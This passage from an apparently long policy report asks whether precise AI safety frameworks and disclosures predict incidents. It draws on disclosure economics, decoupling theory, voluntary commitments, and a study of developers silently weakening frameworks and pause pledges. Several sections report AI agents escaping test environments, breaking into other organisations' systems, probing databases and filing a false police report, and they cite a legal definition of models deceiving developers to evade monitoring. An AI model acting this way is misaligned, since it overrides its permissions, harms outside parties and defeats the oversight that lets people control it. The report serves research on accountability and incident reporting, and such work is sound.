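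Researchers seldom know any of the four factors. Driverless-car companies publish their mileage, but most developers do not say how many people use a system or for what. Detection depends partly on how hard a developer looks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several sources into an index of AI incidents, treats the number of accounts that Anthropic bans as partly a measure of how much Anthropic invests in finding misuse. Similarly, a high reporting rate at a hospital may mean more errors or more willingness to report them.

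Random errors in the incident record would weaken the correlation between answers and incidents, but these errors may not be random. Developers that write candid answers may also look harder for failures and publish more of them, which alone would make their records longer. In the example, a researcher who knew only that A had given the more candid answers would conclude that candour goes with more harm.

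Mengesha and colleagues compared incident counts with estimated exposure. Between 2024 and 2025, the entries that matched their search on chatbots and self-harm rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor, before they removed duplicates. They estimated that the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations with such a response fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number and the number of database entries both rose.

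The estimate is rough. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, their model gave a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per conversation fell. They could make the estimate only because OpenAI had published figures, while Google had released none on how many Gemini users have such conversations.

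Their method compares one period with the next, which avoids some of the problem in the example. If a tenth of a developer's harmful events reach the databases in both years and its recorded events double, then its harmful events have doubled too. Comparing two developers requires the stronger assumption that the databases record the same share of each developer's events.

### Incidents that developers disclosed themselves

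In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the OpenAI case involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case three organisations.

The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent the companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these events. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic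 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines.

Under the AIID's rules, unauthorised access to a real organisation would normally count as an incident. An agent stopped by the developer's own safeguards usually would not, and nobody could count an escape that the developer missed or kept quiet. These two companies therefore have entries that a less watchful or less open competitor with the same failures would not have. The events also show that their containment failed, so being watchful and open does not make them the safer developers. An outsider cannot tell how many other developers have had similar failures.

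Disclosure of this kind is uncommon. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to securities filings and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of those incidents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations among the leaders, but limited progress among the rest. It concluded that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when a developer keeps incident reports internal, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the developer to account.

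### What governments collect

A legal duty to report could reduce the differences in openness between companies. California's SB 53 created one for "critical safety incidents", which it defines as any of these:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, in the act's narrow sense
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
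- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Few of the incidents in the three databases would qualify. On a plain reading, an agent that broke into another company's systems would qualify only if it also injured someone, caused a catastrophe or deceived its developer in the way described.

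A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

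California's public records law does not cover these reports. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so nobody outside government will be able to use it to compare named companies. Officials will know the names but will see only incidents that developers have discovered. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring could comply fully and report nothing.

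The European Union's AI Act has two routes for reporting "serious incidents". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the AI Office under Article 55. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, report to national authorities under Article 73 once the rules for such systems apply.

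European reports will cover more kinds of harm than California's, but the public will not see them either. Mengesha and colleagues note that nothing requires the authorities to combine or publish the two sets of reports, and that the definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious. The Commission could in principle compare the providers that report to it, but it would have to allow for differences in use and in how well each provider detects incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add a third set of reports in 2027, which will also be narrow and need not be published.

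The sources that name companies depend on the press and voluntary disclosure, and the compulsory reports do not name companies publicly. Publication can lag even in aviation, where reporting is long established. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a count of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023, of which only 57% had a published final report.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

Safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, and a short record contains almost no information about their risk. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance. Over three years, the first has a 97% chance of a clean record (0.99³) and the second has an 86% chance (0.95³), so most likely neither will have caused one.

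Pooling developers helps only a little. Suppose 12 developers went three years without a catastrophe, for a total of 36 developer-years. Even if each developer had an 8% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.92³⁶ = 0.05). The clean records would therefore be fairly good evidence against annual risks above 8%, but would hardly help distinguish a 4% risk from a 0.1% risk. An 8% risk for each of the 12 developers would mean an average of about one catastrophe a year.

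Rare accidents that haven't happened yet are missing from incident records, and they can matter more than all the recorded events. For example, a developer's systems might injure 100 people a year, one at a time, and also have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that injures 100,000. The rare accident adds an average of 1,000 injuries a year, ten times as many as the common incidents, but in 99 years out of 100 the record would include only the common ones.

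Small incidents could still act as a warning if they had the same causes as large ones. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* recommends collecting data on both frequent minor problems and rare severe ones, partly because reports of minor problems encourage developers to prevent worse ones. But many common AI harms have little to do with the catastrophes that frameworks address. For example, a developer might halve the number of legal citations its models invent without making them any less useful for building a biological weapon.

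Developers rely on containment to prevent some of the worst outcomes, so an index of cases in which agents left their test environments might be more useful for judging catastrophic risk than thousands of entries about deepfakes and false citations. To use that index to compare developers, though, a researcher would need to know how many tests each developer ran, how closely the developer watched them and whether it reported every failure.

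## Why precise answers might go with fewer incidents, or with more

Economists and sociologists have offered several explanations of how a company's answers relate to its safety, and they disagree about whether precise answers should go with fewer incidents or more. Precise answers should go with fewer incidents if safe developers write more precisely or if precise writing makes a developer safer, but with more if developers write precisely because they expect trouble. If a developer's policy writers never meet its engineers, its documents may have nothing to do with its safety. Some of these explanations predict the same correlation, so researchers need other observations to tell them apart.

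### When silence counts as bad news

The main theoretical case for trusting precise answers comes from economics. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or understate the number, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who earns more when the buyer orders more.

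Economists call this process unravelling when it involves several companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how the company with the best news discloses first, then the next best, and so on until all have disclosed. Suppose three AI developers have each run the same private test, and their safeguards blocked 90%, 60% and 30% of attacks. Customers know the three results but not which developer got which. While all three stay silent, customers assume each blocked the average, 60%. The 90% developer therefore gains by publishing its result. Customers then assume an average of 45% for the other two, so the 60% developer gains by publishing too. Everyone can then work out that the remaining developer blocked only 30%.

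Grossman asked whether laws that compel disclosure achieve anything beyond what laws against lying achieve. In these examples they add nothing, because sellers disclose everything voluntarily. If AI developers behaved this way, California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would be enough to get developers to disclose the facts, and a reader could take any gap in a developer's answers as a bad sign.

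The argument applies only to statements that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to test. Aster's claim to take safety seriously is equally vague, so a sceptical customer should treat it as if Aster had said nothing.

Under unravelling, precise answers are a sign of an existing safety record. Developers that answer a voluntary question should have had better records than those that don't, even before they answered, and answering should not improve those records.

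### Why companies stay silent anyway

Real companies do withhold information, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that harm from disclosure is enough to explain it. Suppose publishing the test result would help attackers and competitors, and this would hurt each developer as much as losing 20 points of credit. The 90% developer still publishes, since 90 − 20 = 70 is better than the 60 it would get if all three stayed silent. The 60% developer would get only 40 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 45. Customers can then identify the safest developer but cannot tell the other two apart. If the loss were below 15 points, the 60% developer would publish as well, and if it were above 30, nobody would.

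Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises two of Verrecchia's results. As the cost of disclosure rises, news must be better before a company will reveal it. A company will reveal less favourable news when its information is more precise, because withholding precise information does it more harm. A developer with a thorough test might therefore publish a middling result that a developer with a rough test would withhold.

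Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have the information. A company with bad news can then hide among companies that have no news (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*).

Suppose that three of twelve developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Of the other nine, three blocked 90% of attacks, three blocked 60% and three blocked 30%. The developers that blocked 90% or 60% publish their results, while the three with bad results and the three with none stay silent. If untested safeguards are on average as good as tested ones, they block 60% of attacks, so customers assume that every silent developer blocks (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45%. Each developer with a bad result therefore appears to block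 15 points more than it does. A law that made nearly every developer run the test would shrink this advantage. If only one developer in ten had no result and the rest were still split evenly among the three scores, customers' estimate for silent developers would fall to 37.5%.

Developers that skip a safety test probably have weaker safeguards than average. If so, silence is a worse sign than the example suggests, because the example assumes that untested safeguards are average.

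Precise answers can also be selective. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst reported one. Most readers of a long system card don't read every result, so they have reason to be just as suspicious. Companies may also stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. For example, a model that refuses many risky requests may please a regulator but annoy a customer.

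None of this explains why Birch volunteered that its AI model had broken into 5 networks. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for openness, or they may fear lawsuits.

### Warnings that protect the company

A company that expects trouble has a legal reason to warn investors, because an earlier warning weakens their case if the trouble comes and they sue the company for hiding the risk. Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, trace this argument to 1994 work by the accounting scholar Douglas Skinner. American securities law has since strengthened the motive by protecting some forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Boilerplate warnings generally do not qualify. On this argument, the riskiest companies would write the most specific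 warnings, and precise answers would go with more incidents.

Where this motive is strong, an investor who sees no warning can infer that the company's lawyers saw little to warn about. Grossman's apple buyer draws the opposite conclusion from silence.

Wang and colleagues distinguish disclosures that investors welcome, such as precautions a company has already taken, from disclosures that they dislike. Companies describe their precautions because of unravelling and their weaknesses because they fear lawsuits. Hope and colleagues' software counts names and dates in both kinds of disclosure, so a study that used it could combine a negative correlation with a positive one and find no correlation overall.

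Fear of lawsuits may also lead developers to give detailed warnings about future risks but vague accounts of past events, because warnings protect a company while admissions give plaintiffs evidence. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, see this problem in AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A developer that complies fully may expose itself to copyright and privacy suits, while the civil penalty for breaking the law is probably at most $2,500 per violation.

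Companies may even warn of risks they do not have. Shen and colleagues point out that when American food labels had to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. If developers listed every conceivable harm, readers could no longer tell from the warnings which developers were dangerous.

If fear of lawsuits is the explanation, warnings should be most specific where lawsuits are most likely, and they should name the kinds of incident that later occur. Researchers have looked for this pattern in security breaches.

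### Promises and discoveries

A precise answer could also make a developer safer, because the developer has more to lose by breaking a promise that others can check. Suppose two weeks before a launch, Birch's new model breaks into 4 of the 20 test networks, one more than its limit allows. A delay would cost $20 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not stop the launch alone, even if the state were certain to find out. But by launching, Birch would also risk losing customers and staff who had relied on the limit. If it expects those losses to exceed $19 million, it will keep the promise. Aster's promise cannot work this way, because nobody could tell when Aster had broken it.

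A developer could make a stronger commitment by promising to compensate customers for damage that its AI agents cause. This promise would resemble the warranties that Grossman analyzes. A car's build quality is hard to describe, but anyone can see when the car breaks down, so a seller can promise to pay if it does. Compensating customers would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Grossman argues that a rational buyer would distrust a seller who offered only partial cover. Grossman treats quality as fixed, but a company that pays for every failure also has a reason to prevent failures.

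Developers can foresee these costs when they draft a framework, so a developer that expects to exceed a strict limit will write a loose limit or none. Strict limits would therefore go with safety even if they never changed a decision. It would be better evidence of commitment if a developer's conduct changed after a promise took effect, and only on the subject of the promise. For example, Birch's limit might delay a model that is good at breaking into networks, but it should not affect how well Birch's chatbot answers medical questions.

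Developers can also learn from a question without promising anything. Suppose a regulator asks Aster how many test networks its model can break into, and the employee answering discovers that nobody has run the test. Aster runs it, finds a weakness and fixes it. This could happen even if the answer stayed confidential and carried no penalty, whereas a commitment works only if breaking it would harm the developer.

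Learning from a regulator's question may make a developer's record look worse. Suppose Aster's systems cause 200 harmful events a year, and Aster detects and reports 10% of them. After the regulator's question, Aster fixes some problems, which cuts the number to 150, and improves its monitoring, so it now detects and reports 40%. Its recorded incidents rise from 20 to 60. To see the improvement, a researcher would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on Aster's monitoring, such as customers' insurance claims.

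Some companies may prefer not to learn about problems. A developer that never runs a test can truthfully say that it has found none, and it avoids creating a document that a plaintiff could use in court.

### A shared cause

Precise documents and safe models may come from the same money, staff and culture. Suppose ten developers have large safety teams and cause 2 harmful events per million sessions, while ten have small teams and cause 6. How precisely they write makes no difference to these rates. But eight of the ten developers with large teams write precisely, because they have the time, and only two of the ten with small teams do. The precise writers average (8 × 2 + 2 × 6) ÷ 10 = 2.8 events per million sessions, and the vague writers average (2 × 2 + 8 × 6) ÷ 10 = 5.2.

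Customers could use this correlation to choose a developer, but a law requiring precise answers would not reduce harm, because the small teams would still cause 6 events per million sessions. The law would also make the correlation useless to customers, since every developer would then write in the same way.

Researchers can test for a shared cause by comparing developers with similar staff and budgets. If those resources explain both precise answers and safety records, the correlation should mostly disappear among these developers. Company size is a poor substitute for these measures. Hope and colleagues found that larger companies tended to write less specific risk sections, so the money to hire more writers does not guarantee precision. Culture is harder to measure than staff or budgets, and a study that ignored it might attribute its effects to the documents.

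### Why there may be no link

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, rather than because they help with the work. A hospital or school without the usual departments and procedures would risk losing funding and public trust. But following every procedure would disrupt the work, so organisations keep displaying policies they don't fully follow. Sociologists call this decoupling, and some see an example in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme.

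Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that decouple their policies from their practice to keep their goals vague and discourage inspection. A limit of 3 networks in 20 is harder to decouple from practice than a promise to take safety seriously, because an inspector could compare the limit with the test results. So if decoupling is common, precise answers should be weak predictors of safety where nobody inspects, but they may be better predictors where somebody does.

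Laws can encourage performative compliance, in which organizations visibly meet a requirement without doing what it was meant to achieve. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges had increasingly accepted these measures as evidence of fair treatment. AI regulators could make the same mistake by accepting a safety framework in the customary format as proof of careful practice.

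Audits do not necessarily show whether a precisely described procedure works. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself, and called the results "rituals of verification". An auditor might confirm that Birch has a written test procedure, a responsible manager and a signed form for each model, without checking whether the twenty networks resemble any that a real attacker would target.

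Even exact figures can be wrong if nobody checks them. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random in 1994 and found that 48% of the products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped these random checks. Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, so his argument cannot explain such labels.

A score can also become less informative about safety once developers try to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Suppose half the variation in developers' scores comes from differences in safety, and half from unrelated differences in writing. The correlation between score and safety is then √(1/2), or 0.71. Once customers use the scores, some developers hire consultants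 to improve their documents, which doubles the total variation without making any model safer. Differences in safety now account for a quarter of the variation, and the correlation falls to √(1/4), or 0.5. If the least safe developers hired the most consultants, the correlation could fall to zero or become negative.

Developers that give vague answers may still be careful. Wang and colleagues note that organisations often withhold details of their security spending and policies to avoid exposing weaknesses. Smith cites a study of conference calls in which managers sometimes refused to answer questions about sums of money, places and times, apparently to protect commercial secrets. Hope and colleagues use software that scores text higher for including these same details. They also found that share prices reacted more to specific risk sections, but only among companies with little proprietary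 information to protect.

One company's need to protect its secrets can even lead others to stay silent. Suppose the 90% developer in the earlier example has such valuable methods that it would lose 50 points by publishing its result. That would leave it with 40, so it stays silent. Customers can't then tell the safest developer from the least safe, and they credit all three with 60%. The 60% developer therefore has nothing to gain by announcing its figure. Regulators could test this explanation with confidential filings, since a careful developer with secrets should give them the details it withholds from the public.

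### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once and cancel out. If specific warnings go with more harm and specific promises with less, a study that combines them might find zero correlation even though both are informative. Scoring warnings and promises separately avoids this. In the table, a minus sign means precise answers go with less harm per unit of use, and a plus sign means more.

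| Mechanism | Predicted sign | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Safer developers reveal more | − | Developers that answer voluntarily already had better records than others with similar resources |
| Fear of lawsuits | + | Warnings are more specific where lawsuits are likelier, and they name the kinds of incident that follow |
| Commitment | − | Conduct improves after a promise takes effect, but only on the subject of the promise and only if a breach is costly |
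| Learning | −, though recorded incidents may rise at first | Conduct improves even when the answer is confidential and carries no penalty |
| Shared cause | − | The correlation mostly disappears among developers with similar staff, budgets and culture |
| Decoupling | 0 | Internal records contradict published policies, and precise answers predict safety only where inspectors check practice |
| Scores as targets | Moves towards 0 | The correlation is stronger in documents that developers wrote before anyone scored them |
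| Secrecy | 0, or + if the safest developers have the most to hide | Developers with vague public answers give regulators detailed confidential ones |

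## Whether developers do what their documents say

If developers don't follow their own policies, even a very precise policy will predict little about harm. Outsiders can check for this by looking for public evidence that a developer kept its promises and by checking whether it later rewrote them.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats,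 and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described.

| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
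| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. If those practices came before the pledges, the scores partly reflect what companies were already doing, and the pledges changed less than one would infer from the scores.

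Companies did best on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, but eight of the 16 made no such models and met the commitment automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero.

The zeros for bounties are probably accurate, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Some of the zeros for security may not be, because a company may keep its security arrangements quiet to avoid helping thieves.

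Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves and left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on them. A company could also earn a point without behaving well overall. Meta earned one for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. No public document could show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

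Two scorers working independently agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is roughly 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as one to "empower" trust and safety teams. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

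Eight of these companies also have SaferAI scores for their safety frameworks, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Both scores are based on public documents, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on both, however it behaves in private. The correlation therefore doesn't show that companies with better frameworks keep more of their promises. The White House evidence also stops at the end of 2024, before most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored, so the comparison can't test whether framework scores predict which companies keep their promises.

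### The Seoul pledges

It is easier to tell whether a company has published a framework than whether it can catch a disloyal employee. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Ten of them did and six did not. Two companies that signed later also published frameworks.

xAI was among the ten. It had also committed to share the results of its evaluations, yet in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, and it posted one only the following month. The company may have run its tests on time. But anyone deciding whether to use Grok 4 in its first weeks had a promise of results and no results.

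### California's case against OpenAI

California's SB 53 made some promises of this kind enforceable from January 2026. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the suit rests on older laws, so it does not test SB 53's penalties. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that state senator Scott Wiener considered this a mistake.

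The state's central allegation is that OpenAI did not do what it said it was doing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But in the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

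OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on standards for the whole industry. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, OpenAI's public statements before July would have misled a careful reader, and more specific statements would have misled that reader further.

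The dispute also concerns OpenAI's answers to investigators, which by the state's account revealed little more than the company had told the public. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the state's complaint, the company sent back "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

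Four advocacy groups brought a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition statute. It describes AI agents trying to get into a university's digital library and an Australian government health database, and a model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

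*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports SB 53's approach but lists basic choices California must make in carrying out the law, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims.

### How often developers rewrite their promises

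A developer whose practice falls short of its policy can change the policy. If a new model exceeds Birch's limit of 3 test networks, Birch can delay the launch, or raise the limit to 5 and publish the new version with a justification. If it raises the limit, an auditor who reads only the current framework will find that Birch complies.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers make such changes and how often they tell readers about them. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the 12 developers that had published one, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that the company will or may do something. A change is "material" if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

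For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of it. There were three possible answers:

- *Announced.* Meta's changelog recorded that its measure for high-risk models had moved from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- *Partly announced.* Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. It had promised to discuss improvements every six months, and the new version required a discussion only every twelve.
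- *Silent.* OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. In the next version only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned it.

There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

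Companies gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%. Strict rates for single revisions ranged from 48% (Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1) to 86% (Microsoft's 2026 update).

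xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu left them out of the rates. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. On the other hand, the rates also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu traced one of these as a check and found five material changes, all marked. Anthropic's prose summaries of the same revision fully identified only three of them.

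Long explanations did not make disclosure much more complete. Anthropic used over 14,000 words to explain its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, but announced 58 of the 86 material changes only partly or not at all. Companies that listed more separate items tended to fully announce a smaller share of their material changes (a rank correlation of −0.58), although eight revisions are too few to be sure of this.

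Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, but the share is still 70% without those cases. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these count as strengthening, only about 48% of all the changes were for the worse, so the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

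Companies were also less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If the changes were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 45. They are not fully independent, because one team may write a whole document and its changelog, but weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. By the lenient standard, the difference almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without saying whether the promise had become weaker or stronger than left it out altogether.

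Zhu notes that this pattern fits decoupling, since an organisation that displays a policy to outsiders has reason to describe what it adds and omit what it loosens. But Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

### How reliable these figures are

Zhu, the only author, held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the checks. No second person coded any of the changes. The models might share blind spots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study.

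The checks support some results more than others. Two Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, scoring at least 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. But they scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

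Most of those disagreements were about the line between announced and partly announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which the coding runs had disagreed, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most altered promises became weaker is therefore fairly solid, but the exact share that companies failed to announce depends more on the coder.

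### Weaker pledges to pause

The most important promises in a framework are promises to stop. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But the texts Zhu compared show that all four companies loosened their rules on stopping or releasing models.

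In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities. In 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and did not mention the change in its changelog. It still committed to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and to resume only once that security was in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It now promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, and only while it keeps a significant lead.

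This time the company gave a long explanation. It said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable in current conditions, and that the industry would have to deal with some of the risks together.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their rules depend on competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and the changelog discloses this. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta used to say it would not release a model that crossed its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release if strong evidence shows that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

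The argument for such clauses is that a pause by one company prevents little harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month, and that the more careful company loses influence by pausing. But each company's restraint then depends on the least careful of its serious competitors. If all four had kept their old rules, one reckless developer could have put the other three at a disadvantage, whereas under the new rules it could release some of them from their promises.

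Raters have not treated the retreat as decisive. Anthropic still came first in the July index, with a C+, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The index has 37 indicators, so a company can score lower on its pledge to pause and make up the difference on other indicators.

### Are precise promises withdrawn more often?

Many of the commitments that developers weakened had contained numbers. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x", but later deleted the figure and the dates. xAI had promised to deploy models only if their dishonesty rate on the MASK test was below 50%, then replaced that promise with general criteria for acceptable risk. Naver, a South Korean company, dropped a rule that a sixfold improvement in performance would trigger a new assessment.

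A developer may be more likely to withdraw a precise promise than a vague one, because a precise promise can prevent a release the developer wants to make. Birch may one day have to choose between keeping its limit and launching a model. Aster will never face that choice because it promised only not to release a model "whose risks outweigh its benefits", and it can judge the risks more leniently with each model without changing that promise.

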